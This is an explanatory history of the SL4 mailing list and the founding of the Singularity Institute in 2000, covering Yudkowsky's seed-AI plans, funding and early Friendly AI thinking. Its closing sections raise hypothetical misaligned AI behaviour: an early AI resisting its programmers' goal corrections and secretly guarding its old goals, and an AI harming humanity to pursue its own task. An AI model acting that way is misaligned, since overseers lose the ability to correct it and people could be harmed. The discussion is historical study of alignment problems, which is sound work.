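# SL4 and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, July 2000

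## The mailing lists and the plan for an institute, 1999 to July 2000

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was an American nonprofit whose founders wanted to build an artificial intelligence that could improve its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in Georgia on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 and now works on AI safety. SIAI grew out of email discussion lists, where the founders argued with one another and with their first critics, and out of a long web document in which Yudkowsky called for such an institute almost seven months before it was founded.

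### The Extropians and the idea of the Singularity

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. Most leaned libertarian, and they talked mainly on their mailing list. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, lists the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the prominent members.

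Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, was reading the list by the time he was 17, and it already exasperated him. Someone had spoken well of nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, and several members had discussed introducing themselves to that person, but nobody did. In November 1996 Yudkowsky wrote to the person himself, in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and remarked that "the concept of actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to the group.

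Yudkowsky wanted people to act on the Singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had set out the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky used the word to mean the creation of such an intelligence, and he treated it as a goal.

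He also devised a scale of "future shock levels" for how much strange technology a person can contemplate calmly. Level 0 is the ordinary person, who is comfortable with everyday technology such as mobile phones. Level 1 is the early adopter, who is comfortable with virtual reality. Level 2 is the typical science-fiction fan, who can calmly contemplate exploring the galaxy. Level 3 includes human-equivalent AI, and Yudkowsky placed the Extropians there. Level 4 is the Singularity, with minds far beyond the human and the end of life as anyone has known it. SL4 is short for Shock Level Four, so Extropians could tell from the name that the new list started one level above their own.

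The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, shared the scale with its readers. Its *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* suggested that readers had probably found their level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones looked flaky. People soon began using the scale to rank themselves by what fascinated them. Yudkowsky pointed out to the Extropians in October 2000, in the thread *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, that he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked a person. He put New Agers at about minus three by that test, since pyramids could still impress them.

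### The Singularitarian list

In April 1999 Yudkowsky opened his own mailing list for people who meant to bring the Singularity about. He posted its charter to the Extropians list on 5 April in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999). The charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th", and Timelines repeats the March date. This looks like a slip, because 11 March was a Thursday and the announcement sets the launch for 11 April, a Sunday.

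In the charter, Yudkowsky wrote in friendly terms about the Extropians list, which he called SL4's parent, but was blunt about three complaints he had heard repeatedly: there was too little discussion of what to do now, the people talking had no resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to approve every applicant himself, and he admitted that his standards were neither independent nor fair. The movement had plenty of intelligent people but little money, so he was willing to relax the test of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who thought he or she might be interested. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and thought they would not tolerate a noisy list. Four days later, in *Singularitarians policy* (1999), he answered the question of whether the list was only for rich people. He said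 that volunteers, writers and students were welcome too, but that the quality had to be high enough for people whose time was valuable.

The topic rules were stricter still. A member could post an opinion piece, someone could respond, and the author could answer, but then the exchange had to stop. Under Yudkowsky's full topic list, anyone who wanted to continue could take the argument to the Extropians or wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality. He also excluded philosophy, ethics (beyond a brief citation) and the question of whether a given future is desirable in principle. This kept the list practical, but it also meant that the people most committed to creating a superhuman mind could not debate there at any length whether they should. Yudkowsky sent that debate back to the Extropians.

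On 1 January 2000, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the term "Singularitarian" to a person who acts to make a singularity more likely. An older usage had covered anyone who believed that technological progress would cause one. He allowed for degrees, counting help given when a chance came along as 25 percent, looking for chances as 50, and planning and creating them as 80. Under a further condition, which he called Globalism, a Singularitarian could be motivated by the prospect of godhood, provided it was open to everyone else as well. Somebody who wanted a private Singularity did not qualify.

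### SL4

Timelines dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000 and describes the list's subjects as transhumanism, superintelligent AI and risks to human existence. The day before, Julian Assange (2000), a programmer who later founded WikiLeaks, had asked the Extropians whether their list had a moderated or filtered version, free of its paranoiacs and "area 51 debutantes". Nothing connects his request with the new list, but others also wanted a smaller, better-run list.

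SL4's rules from 2000 have not been found. The closest evidence is a later remark by Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, that SL4 was a moderated "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and preferred advanced subjects to going over the basics again. On a page for its chat room, online in 2004, SL4 described the room as sometimes friendly to newcomers, unlike the mailing list. The Singularitarian list was for projects and requests for help, whereas SL4 had room for conversation among people who already knew what the Singularity was.

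SL4 was first hosted on onelist, a free service for email groups funded by advertisements at the foot of each message. By April 2001 the archive was on a site called Sysopmind. Arctic Fox (2001), a member of the Extropians list, directed people there if they wanted to read SL4's recent discussions of open-source AI.

On 12 March 2000 a member called Patrick forwarded to the list a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) was about to appear in *Wired*. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let people release things that copy themselves. These are very hard to recall once released, and, unlike nuclear weapons, they might be within reach of a single malicious person. Joy had no clear answer when asked how he would prevent this.

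Three weeks later Greg A (2000) replied with a proposal to extend human control of the universe through "social automation", software that reinforces basic human social traits and spreads only when people choose to buy it. His working example was a telephone assistant that he rated at the level of a high-school intern. He was also chief executive of Fact Technologies, which was developing the technology, so his reply was partly a sales pitch. It is weak evidence of what the list was usually like, but it shows that moderation and a forbidding name did not keep every post at Shock Level Four.

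### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky shared Joy's fear of nanotechnology but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He had published that conclusion ten weeks before the *Post* article, in a document he announced to the Extropians on New Year's Day. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described the document as a vision of how to reach the Singularity by open-source AI development, with a target date of 2010 and an estimate of the starting cost. The document was 403 kilobytes long, and its longest section dealt with what to do if nanotechnology came first.

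The idea had come to him before dawn on 28 April 1999, a little over two weeks after the Singularitarian list opened. The surviving copy of the plan includes changes made up to April 2001, among them a notice that much of it had become obsolete once the institute existed. But the table of contents in the January announcement lists the same sections as this copy, so at least the structure is original.

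Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that AI was the best candidate for creating the Singularity and that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, so AI had to come first. The year 2010 was his guess at the deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, not a forecast, and he thought 2005 would have been better.

Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought this was far too large a job for one team, and argued that a project working alone would use up its money on the tools needed to write the tools. He proposed that volunteers develop the core software in the open, as they had developed Linux, and that companies build an industry on top of it for profit.

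That second step needed a product, and Yudkowsky chose a modest one, an AI that would help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Earlier AI ventures had promised to replace human experts, a promise he called a minefield. By his figure, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a moderate saving would give firms a reason to adopt the product. He also chose it because an AI that is good at understanding source code has taken a step towards understanding its own code.

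The technology came in fourteen stages, which Yudkowsky had worked out backwards from the last. Two lines of development ran through them:

- Flare was to be a new programming language in which programs and data would both be written in XML, a format that is easy to extend and annotate.
- Aicore was to be a general framework for AI programs. A developer would add a "domdule", a module for one domain such as cash-flow analysis, and the framework would supply planning, prediction and the other general skills.

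The first Aicore was meant to equal or surpass Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design. Firms would use later versions, and the improvements they made would go back to the project. The plan then called for a self-optimizing compiler (a compiler translates source code into machine instructions), AI in general use, and a full seed AI called Elisson. The fourteenth stage was "Transcendence". Yudkowsky expected to rent supercomputers for the final run, which he called the Last Program. He had earlier planned to spread it across the Internet, but dropped the idea because such a public project would invite protest and regulation.

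Very little of this existed. Yudkowsky admitted that Flare had no finished design, only half a megabyte of notes, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". The first Aicore was "simply an idea" that would take him at least a month to turn into a design. He also doubted that any team could build it without what he called Specialist-level help. This is hard to reconcile with the case for open source. Volunteers can test and extend a working core, as they did with Linux, but this core was still only Yudkowsky's idea, and he expected more research problems in developing it.

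Under the plan, the institute would fund the first prototype, provide legal and web infrastructure for the open-source project, and later pay for the seed AI. Yudkowsky wanted it to be a nonprofit so that it could apply for foundation grants and donors could deduct their gifts from tax. He expected one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff once a major sponsor appeared. In the long run he looked to Silicon Valley millionaires for funding, reasoning that even charities that solicit small gifts get about 80 percent of their money from a few large donors.

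He also planned for legal obstacles. If legislators made the work too difficult in the United States, the project should be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If they banned AI outright, the volunteers might have to go underground and submit their code anonymously.

### The founders in the summer of 2000

Yudkowsky was 20 when the institute began. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future* (1999), he had introduced himself to a stranger as a "scary futurological extremist" and the author of two web pages, "Staring Into the Singularity" and "Coding a Transhuman AI". The second, from 1998, was his design for a seed AI. Any reputation he had came from pages like these and his posts to the mailing lists.

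Brian Atkins was a regular on the Extropians list, where in June 1999, at 25, he called himself an old fogey. He was then rather wary of the Singularity, and thought it might be nice to get out into space before it happened, or to send an uploaded copy of himself, a mind running on a computer, to watch from afar. Yudkowsky replied that at the current rate nobody would upload a human before 2040, and that the next galaxy would not be far enough away. Timelines records little about Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel, beyond her name among the founders.

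A year later Brian Atkins no longer talked about safe distances. Early in July 2000 somebody on the list belittled his interests as "playing a bit with computers" and recommended working within the political system. Atkins answered that a Singularity changes the world much faster, and asked why political discussion would be a better use of his time. Another member objected that the Singularity might arrive in its own time, or gradually. On 7 July, in the thread *Singularity vs. politics*, Yudkowsky took Atkins's side. He wrote that such doubts suit a spectator deciding whether he needs a pension plan, but that a person who wants to accomplish something has to pick the method most likely to work and, in the end, "make a quantitative estimate".

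He gave no estimate in that message, though the objection needed one. Atkins's comparison holds only if a few people with computers can bring the Singularity forward. If they cannot, its speed is no argument against politics. Yudkowsky's signature on the message included a web address at the institute's domain, twenty days before the founding.

### What survives of the record

The Extropians list is the best preserved of the three. Its archive for August 2000 indexes 1,633 messages, on subjects from the Concorde crash to soy, gun control and Yudkowsky's name. The dates in the index run from 1996 to 2036, presumably because some members had not set their computers' clocks. The list was once open only to paying members, who could not pass messages on, and nobody archived its early traffic. When Yudkowsky learned this in June 1999, he wrote a message largely in capital letters that compared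 the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

The exchange about Joy comes from a mirror of the SL4 archive that is still online. Searches by subject and by author turn up no SL4 messages from July or August 2000, the weeks around the founding. They may not be lost, but for now the discussion from those weeks has to come from the Extropians list. Some later SL4 messages also survive on that list because members forwarded them, as Atkins (2000) did in October with one by the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel. The Singularitarian list was semi-confidential by its charter, and its members were not supposed to quote it anywhere.

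The surviving copies of Yudkowsky's early web pages are later revisions, so it is hard to be sure of their wording before the founding. The Internet Archive's first snapshot of the institute's own site dates from 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding. Yudkowsky later wrote on his personal site that everything he had produced up to 2002 was "completely obsolete".

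## Incorporation and early money, July 2000 to April 2001

Yudkowsky began asking how to set up a nonprofit most of a year before he did it. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the Extropians about the Foresight Institute and the Extropy Institute (ExI), the nonprofit behind their list. He wanted to know how many people had founded each one, where the first money came from, how they had incorporated and what their charters said. He added that readers could surely guess why he was asking, but should not take it as a promise.

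### Three incorporators and two dates

The institute's "About" page, as quoted by Timelines, gives 27 July as the date of incorporation. The three founders set it up as a nonprofit corporation under Georgia law, so it had no shareholders and could not pay out profits to the people who ran it. For tax purposes, its stated aim was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

The Wikipedia article on the institute as it stood in 2005, which survives in a blog post called *Yudkowsky* (2005), puts the founding in Atlanta on 22 July rather than 27 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins. The later date has better support because it comes from the institute itself and refers to incorporation, though the institute's tax return for 2000 gives only the month. 22 July was also a Saturday, when a state office was unlikely to register anything. Perhaps the founders signed the papers that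 weekend and Georgia registered the corporation the following Thursday, but this is a guess.

Another possibility, which fits less well, is that the state sent the papers back for correction. Under the Georgia Secretary of State's current published rules, a corrected filing counts from the day the office first received it, so a delay would not create a second legal date. The articles of incorporation should settle the matter. The 2005 article referred readers to them and to the bylaws, but no copy of either has been found.

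Sabine Atkins introduced herself to the Extropians list in September with *Introducing another Atkins* (Atkins, 2000). She wrote that she was 30, came from Fürth in Bavaria and had moved to the United States in July, the month of the founding. She had subscribed to the list since late 1998, mostly without posting, and had met Brian there. A history that the Singularity Institute published in 2011 describes both Atkinses as "internet entrepreneurs", but she called herself a foreign-language correspondent who was switching to web development and system administration.

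She and Brian signed their messages that autumn as directors of the institute. Yudkowsky signed his as "Research Fellow", a title he had chosen partly for tax reasons.

### A fellow, not an employee

Six days after the incorporation, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Research Fellowship rules?*, asked the Extropians how the institute should pay him. Several people had advised it to avoid having employees if possible, so the remaining options were to pay him as a contractor or through a fellowship. He thought a fellowship matched the work he would be doing until the institute could start a coding project with several programmers, which would not be "for a while yet".

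He asked whether to file a W-4, the form that tells an American employer how much income tax to withhold, or to pay the tax himself, and if so, whether to pay it quarterly or once a year. He also asked whether he could deduct his health insurance if he was not an employee.

A member who signed as Bonnie replied the same evening that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would look at the substance of the relationship, not what the parties called it. She said nobody could answer such questions accurately without knowing all his circumstances, and offered to talk privately if he had no tax adviser in Atlanta.

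An employer has to withhold income tax from wages and pay half of the worker's Social Security and Medicare taxes. The IRS has good reason to look past the label, since any employer could otherwise escape both duties by renaming its staff. The main test of whether a worker is an employee is how far the payer controls what the worker does and how.

Yudkowsky replied within two hours that he realized this. He had looked into the legal differences and concluded that "fellowship" was the best description, at least until a project with several programmers began. He may well have been right, since a lone researcher who sets his own problems is not much like an ordinary employee. But he did not say who would direct his work, which is what the IRS would have asked, and the number of programmers is only indirectly relevant to that question.

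The arrangement seems to have lasted. Brandon Reinhart, in *SIAI—An Examination*, found in the institute's tax filings that its grants in 2002, 2003 and 2004 had gone to Yudkowsky for work on artificial intelligence.

### Who paid

Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the money to start the institute, which did not accept public donations until April 2001. When Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, he had thought grants from private foundations might be the best source of money in the early stages. The institute's "About" page still described it as funded solely by individual donors after it had received its tax exemption.

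The founders are not known to have said how much the Atkinses gave, but the institute's tax form suggests an upper limit. For 2000 it filed Form 990-EZ, the short version of the annual return for tax-exempt organizations. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000) reserved the short form for organizations with gross receipts under $100,000 and total assets under $250,000 at the end of the year. If the institute used the right form, it took in less than $100,000 from all sources, including the Atkinses, in its first five months. That total would not include anything the couple paid for directly.

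A more exact figure should exist, because MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the 2000 and 2001 returns among its published filings. Reinhart had no data for either year and left those rows of his spreadsheet empty. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the institute's funding doubled every year up to 2002, which is not hard from a small base, but the article gives no amounts.

### The price of a seed AI

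The founders could start on this scale partly because Yudkowsky had come to think the project would be cheap. On 24 September 2000, while arguing on the Extropians list about whether an AI would want to be friendly, he complained that nobody was taking in his distinctions. Samantha Atkins, a software developer not related to Brian, told him that the leader of the greatest project in human history had better learn to motivate people.

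Yudkowsky disagreed. He expected a seed AI to cost less in total than a typical major corporation had spent on Y2K projects, which repaired programs that stored the year as two digits and might fail in 2000. He wrote that he used to think in terms of the greatest project in history and was glad he had stopped, since he did not think they would get the largest budget in history.

About forty minutes later Yudkowsky sent a correction. He wrote that he could be "big-time wrong", and that "expect" was probably too strong a word for what he only "currently visualized". He pictured using fewer resources the better he understood AI, but said that for all he knew his estimate might start rising thirty seconds after the project began.

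The warning deserves at least as much weight as the guess, because no budget supported the figure. The trend he described was in his own expectations, which he had not tested by working on an actual program. By September he had replaced January's plan for an AI industry with a private research team as his main plan, largely because of his new design in the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". If that design was wrong, the saving was wrong too, and he kept the older, more expensive plan as a fallback.

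The institute could not have afforded even the cheap version. The largest companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Y2K, and a bill of only $10 million would have been at least a hundred times what the institute received in 2000.

The estimate also affected how Yudkowsky thought about support. He told Samantha Atkins that a small project needed only a "rather small number" of people to understand it, and that most of those would do so at the first try. He wished he knew more about dealing with people but no longer gave it such a high priority. This position was awkward because the institute would soon be asking strangers for money.

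### "JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!"

Yudkowsky's argument for donations predated the institute. In June 2000 a member of the Extropians list defended giving to a project called Greenstar, arguing that a safer and more prosperous world would have more resources for transhumanist technology. Yudkowsky objected that this did not address how much good a dollar would do if it went to a transhumanist organization.

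He gave a number himself in October, in an argument over the Extropy Institute's membership dues. Russell (2000), who had mailed out ExI's renewal requests, says in *ExI Membership* that they prompted a member called Ian Arcatling to warn the list against joining. Arcatling complained that members got nothing for their money and might as well flush it down the toilet. After several people explained that the dues were really a donation, he conceded with some sarcasm that paying ExI was just like giving to CARE or the Red Cross, except that one also got the satisfaction of supporting "the revolution".

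Yudkowsky took the comparison with charities seriously, replying that nearly all charities put their cause ahead of benefits for members and that ExI aimed to change the world. But he admitted that he had felt a little ignored after sending in his own $55, and suggested a quarterly newsletter.

The thread continued under the title "JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!", where another member, Zero Powers, questioned Yudkowsky's line "Your dollars accomplish around a hundred times as much". He did not agree with Arcatling, but he thought Yudkowsky's comments might be just as overstated. Yudkowsky's original post has not turned up, but the line and the exchange about it survive in a reply by Brian Atkins that quotes them.

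Yudkowsky's defence was a comparison between a dollar given to ExI and a dollar given to an ordinary charity, with the Red Cross as his example. SIAI was not part of the comparison. He supposed that ExI would spend $1 million in total before the Singularity, which he thought was probably a huge overestimate, and that it would contribute a hundredth of one percent to the "win". On those figures, ten dollars given to ExI would save six lives. He thought the Red Cross would struggle to save another six lives with another thousand dollars.

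He did not write out the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct. The world had about six billion people in 2000. A hundredth of one percent of that is 600,000, and $1 million divided by 600,000 lives is about $1.67 each, or six lives for $10. The Red Cross figure is $1,000 for six lives, which gives the factor of a hundred.

He also reached the same result another way, by supposing that ExI's existence brings the Singularity forward by four days. About 150,000 people died each day, so a four-day gain would save about 600,000 lives if the Singularity ends death.

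The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends on the size of ExI's contribution, which Yudkowsky put at a hundredth of one percent without giving a reason. If it was one part in a million, ExI has no advantage over the Red Cross, and below that the Red Cross does better. Nobody on the list could tell whether the contribution was one part in ten thousand or one part in a million. Yudkowsky also wrote "assuming we win", so the result needs to be multiplied by the chance of winning, which he left out. He calculated an average over ExI's whole budget, but a member deciding whether to pay $55 needs to know what the next $55 will do.

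In a reply that Andy Toth quoted the same day, Powers still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the good that ExI did. Brent Allsop, another member, asked Powers for a more realistic value and argued that money spent now was surely worth more to the effort than money spent in ten or twenty years. Allsop's request was fair, but Yudkowsky had not justified his own number either.

Samantha Atkins hoped that Yudkowsky was joking. She doubted that reaching the Singularity would be a net good, and if it was not, ExI's contribution might be negative. Brian Atkins replied that by "the Singularity" Yudkowsky meant a friendly one, and that ExI's discussions helped make AI researchers aware of the difference. Under that definition, the estimate must also include the probability that the outcome is friendly, which neither Brian Atkins nor Yudkowsky supplied.

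### Tax exemption and the first public appeal

SIAI could not yet use such arguments for itself. Georgia handles incorporation, but the IRS grants exemption from federal income tax, and the institute waited more than eight months for it. On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute was now a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It would take donations by cheque or PayPal, which donors could now deduct from their taxable income.

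For an American donor who itemized deductions and paid tax at 28 percent, a $100 gift would now cost $72. The institute was classed as a public charity, but American tax law normally treats a charity funded by one family as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The institute therefore had a legal as well as a financial reason to find donors besides the Atkinses.

Foresight carried a longer notice on its website, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, under the line "from the IRS-gods-have-smiled dept." Yudkowsky, one of Foresight's Senior Associates, sent it in. It listed credit cards as a third way to pay and included a reminder about a session on the Singularity at Foresight's gathering that weekend. Neither notice set a target or explained what a given sum would pay for.

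Three years later the institute was still raising money on a small scale. In May 2004 its new executive director, Tyler Emerson, sent its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, to SL4. In it, Emerson (2004) asked major donors to pledge a combined $10,000 to match other donors' gifts for 90 days. The first pledge was for $2,000. All the money was to go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, whose title was still Research Fellow.

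The bulletin also listed the donors for March and April. Their gifts come to about $9,000 if the monthly donors paid twice, and two people gave roughly nine-tenths of it. In 2000, Yudkowsky had expected a few large donors to give only 80 percent. The matching campaign did better than planned. It had raised $35,000 by October, according to the 2005 Wikipedia article.

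## The stated mission: to build a self-improving AI

When the institute began taking donations in April 2001, Yudkowsky told Foresight's readers that it was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. In the long term, he wrote, it intended to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI smarter than a human.

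The institute's tax returns gave a shorter purpose, to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Timelines dates that wording to 2000 to 2006. In both versions, the institute planned to build the AI itself. The tax wording is weaker evidence about July 2000 than it seems, because organizations file their returns after the year ends. The word "Friendly" may reflect what the founders thought in 2001, and Yudkowsky's ideas about friendliness changed a good deal in between.

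### How a seed AI was supposed to work

Yudkowsky invented the term "seed AI". In November 1999 he defined it for the Extropians as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall architecture. The AI keeps redesigning itself until it has either got all it can out of the available hardware or become intelligent enough to create nanotechnology, presumably so that it can build better hardware.

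Yudkowsky announced the first version of his design, "Coding a Transhuman AI" (CaTAI), in September 1998, when it was 210 kilobytes long and about half finished. His alternative titles included "Applied Theology 101: Fast Burn Transcendence". In May 2000 he wrote of version 2.0a, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." His notice for Foresight's readers, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, was more restrained, describing the work as a paper on how to build a general intelligence and on the particular problems of one that modifies itself. Version 2.2 followed on 7 September, six weeks after the founding.

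The first working version did not need general intelligence. In September 2000 a member of the Extropians list suggested that the AI might start as a smart coding aid, then become as bright as a very dumb person but with a gift for programming, and then reach human equivalence. People would have to direct the early versions, which, like Eurisko and Cyc (Lenat's huge hand-written database of common sense), could not choose their own goals. Yudkowsky agreed, though he thought some of the phases might go by too fast.

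Programming came first because an AI that can program can work on its own code. Yudkowsky also thought people were badly equipped for programming. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he compared a human programmer to a blind painter with no visual cortex who has to draw a picture pixel by pixel. An AI could have the part that human programmers lack, which he called a "codic cortex".

Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, doubted that the codic cortex could do much. In a passage that Dan Fabulich quoted on 20 May 2000, Finney wrote that existing technology could already make small local improvements to code, and that anything further requires a deep understanding of what the code is for. He asked whether the codic cortex was supposed to be more than an optimizing compiler. Fabulich answered that it could do part of the work, but would need the rest of the mind to give it something to do.

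Three days later another member, Billy Brown, gave a fuller answer. He said an AI without a codic cortex would write code as people do, with conscious thought at every step. Its developers could then replace this conscious work with specialized software, one piece at a time. They might add a system for modelling software components, a library of code generators that the AI could extend, or a short-term memory that holds more than the five to seven things a person can think about at once. Brown admitted that all this would take a huge amount of work, but said each piece would help a little. In the end the AI would write machine code several orders of magnitude faster than a person, and no person would be able to understand it.

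Finney's compiler is an example of how the loop can fail. Suppose a programmer runs an optimizing compiler on its own source code, and the new copy runs 25 percent faster. The new copy still produces the same output as the old one, so a second pass changes nothing and the loop stops.

A seed AI needs gains that help it find further gains. Suppose it takes 100 days to find a change that makes it 25 percent faster at redesigning itself. If the next such gain is equally hard to find, the AI finds it in 80 days, the one after that in 64, and so on. These intervals always add up to less than 500 days, however many there are, so the AI would hit the limits of its hardware before then. But if each gain is 25 percent harder to find than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every gain takes 100 days. If each is 50 percent harder, the second takes 120 days and the tenth about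 516.

The AI improves itself in all three cases, but only the first gives the very rapid rise that Yudkowsky thought most likely. Which case applies depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. In July 1999 someone on the list worried that an AI working only on itself would go round in circles. Yudkowsky replied that self-optimization breaks down into subproblems varied enough to prevent this, and that other fields could supply ideas where progress would otherwise stall. His reply did not address how quickly the problems get harder. He still treated that question as open in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he wrote that nobody had formally modelled smarter minds producing still smarter ones.

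The work was to begin with something much simpler than a self-improving AI. *Milestones for GISAI*, an SL4 message from August 2001, lists the steps for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the successor to CaTAI. One milestone was to have several symbols that the programmers had written by hand, such as "three billiard balls".

### From an AI industry to a private team

On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the incorporation, Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. In a note quoted in Timelines, he explained that the institute now existed and that CaTAI 2 had led to "fundamental shifts in AI strategy". The fourteen stages of the January plan became three, all stages of a single seed AI that a private research team would design. Yudkowsky added that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute had no current plan for open-source development.

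This was a large reversal in eight months. In January he had wanted open-source users for their intelligence as well as their labour. He changed course mainly because he now expected the project to be cheap.

Yudkowsky gave further reasons on 23 September, when Samantha Atkins challenged him about keeping the technology closed. He said he had begun to think about how people might misuse a half-finished seed AI, then corrected himself to say he meant the economic fallout more than misuse. If people had to live on this planet for another fifty years, he would say "to heck with it, humanity will adjust", but he thought the Singularity could spare them the disruption. He had also come to doubt that an AI industry would help much with building the seed AI. Finally, few people had shown that they understood CaTAI, and he had seen no one extend it to an area he had not covered.

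The last reason is fairly weak. CaTAI 2 had been out for four months, and volunteers had a long theoretical paper to read but no program to run. The worry about economic fallout is a stronger reason, but it supports secrecy only if the Singularity comes soon. If a seed AI takes fifty years, by Yudkowsky's own reasoning the institute should have published its work and let the world adjust.

The institute did not give up open source altogether. In July 2001 it announced work on the programming language Flare under Dmitriy Myshkin, and the 2005 Wikipedia article describes Flare as an open-source project. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

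### How safety entered the mission

Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving AI before he saw any need to make it friendly. In an exchange preserved in a December 1998 message, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really is the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings will follow the same reasoning, so people can rely on them. If such beings were not bound by morality, he added, "we have a REAL problem". Nick Bostrom was not at all certain that superintelligence implies morality, since some very intelligent humans are very wicked.

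In the first version of CaTAI, Yudkowsky was confident that programmers did not need to give the AI any initial goals. It would work out "Interim" goals for itself and act on them while it looked for the meaning of life. By 14 September 2000 he wanted to give it default goals as well, in case there was no meaning of life to find.

Yudkowsky's position that autumn therefore depended on whether an objective morality exists. He wrote on 6 September that if one does, the AI will find it and the programmers' suggestions will "get junked anyway". If none exists, all ultimate goals are arbitrary. He had written on 5 September that a superintelligence should then do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do".

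That phrase leaves out a step, because an AI with arbitrary goals has no reason to do what people ask unless doing so is one of its goals. Yudkowsky supplied the step on 7 September, when a member asked why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. He replied that the danger was indifference, since the AI might see no particular difference between humans and other matter and use people for spare parts. Friendliness would be among its goals, he said, only because "the programming team put it there."

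Yudkowsky was very sure that the team could do this. When another member supposed that controlling an AI would be a main research area for the institute, he answered that nobody does "research" on this: "One gets it right the first time." An AI that was a friend would, in his view, recover from its programmers' mistakes. If it was not yet smart enough to avoid its own mistakes, he wrote in the same thread, it should realize this and help add safeguards. But this argument assumes that the programmers already got the friendship right, and an AI with a mistake in its goals may not want help.

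Yudkowsky's confidence came mainly from looking at himself. On 14 September he explained that he meant to give the AI the same abstract goal system he had. He said that if he had to write a complete set of instructions for a superintelligence "RIGHT NOW", he could, but only by taking some dangerous shortcuts, which mostly meant relying for a time on trustworthy humans.

Two weeks later he was posing problems to the list that look very much like research. One, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2000), concerns a seed AI that treats everything it does, from chess to rewriting its own code, as a means to friendliness. Because the best move in chess is the same for a friendly AI and a hostile one, the AI would learn a great deal about chess and programming but almost nothing about friendliness, which would stay "crystalline and brittle" at the top of the system. This leaves open whether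 a later, much smarter version would still put friendliness first.

The other problem was how to correct a mistake in the goals of an early AI. Changing an AI's goals interferes with the goals it already has, so he asked why it would let the programmers change them. As a bonus question, he asked how the programmers could tell if the AI had realized that it had to protect its old goals in secret. He said he would post his solutions later and ruled out "ad-hoc patches". *Corrigibility*, a paper he published with three colleagues in 2015, addressed the problem of correcting an AI but did not solve it.

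On 6 November Yudkowsky conceded that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken objective morality as the default assumption. He wrote that he had since got over this and was working on a section of CaTAI about friendliness. He circulated a draft for comment in April 2001, and in June the institute published it separately.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is close to book length. It defines an AI that can make real-world plans as Friendly if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method fails once the AI outgrows it. He also thought it safer to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. He summarized the aim as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity",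 and warned that this would make sense to people but not to a young AI.

In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that Marvin Minsky, who had attended his talk on Friendly AI, was still worrying that an AI might wipe out humanity to stop people interfering with its work on the Goldbach Conjecture. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses a similar objection, in which an AI turns the solar system into a computer to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied that the story is alarming because everyone who hears it knows the act is unfriendly. He suggested that if an AI fully understood how people make that judgement, there might be no need for compromises in its design. But Minsky's AI could know exactly why people object and still pursue its proof, so it would also need the right goal.

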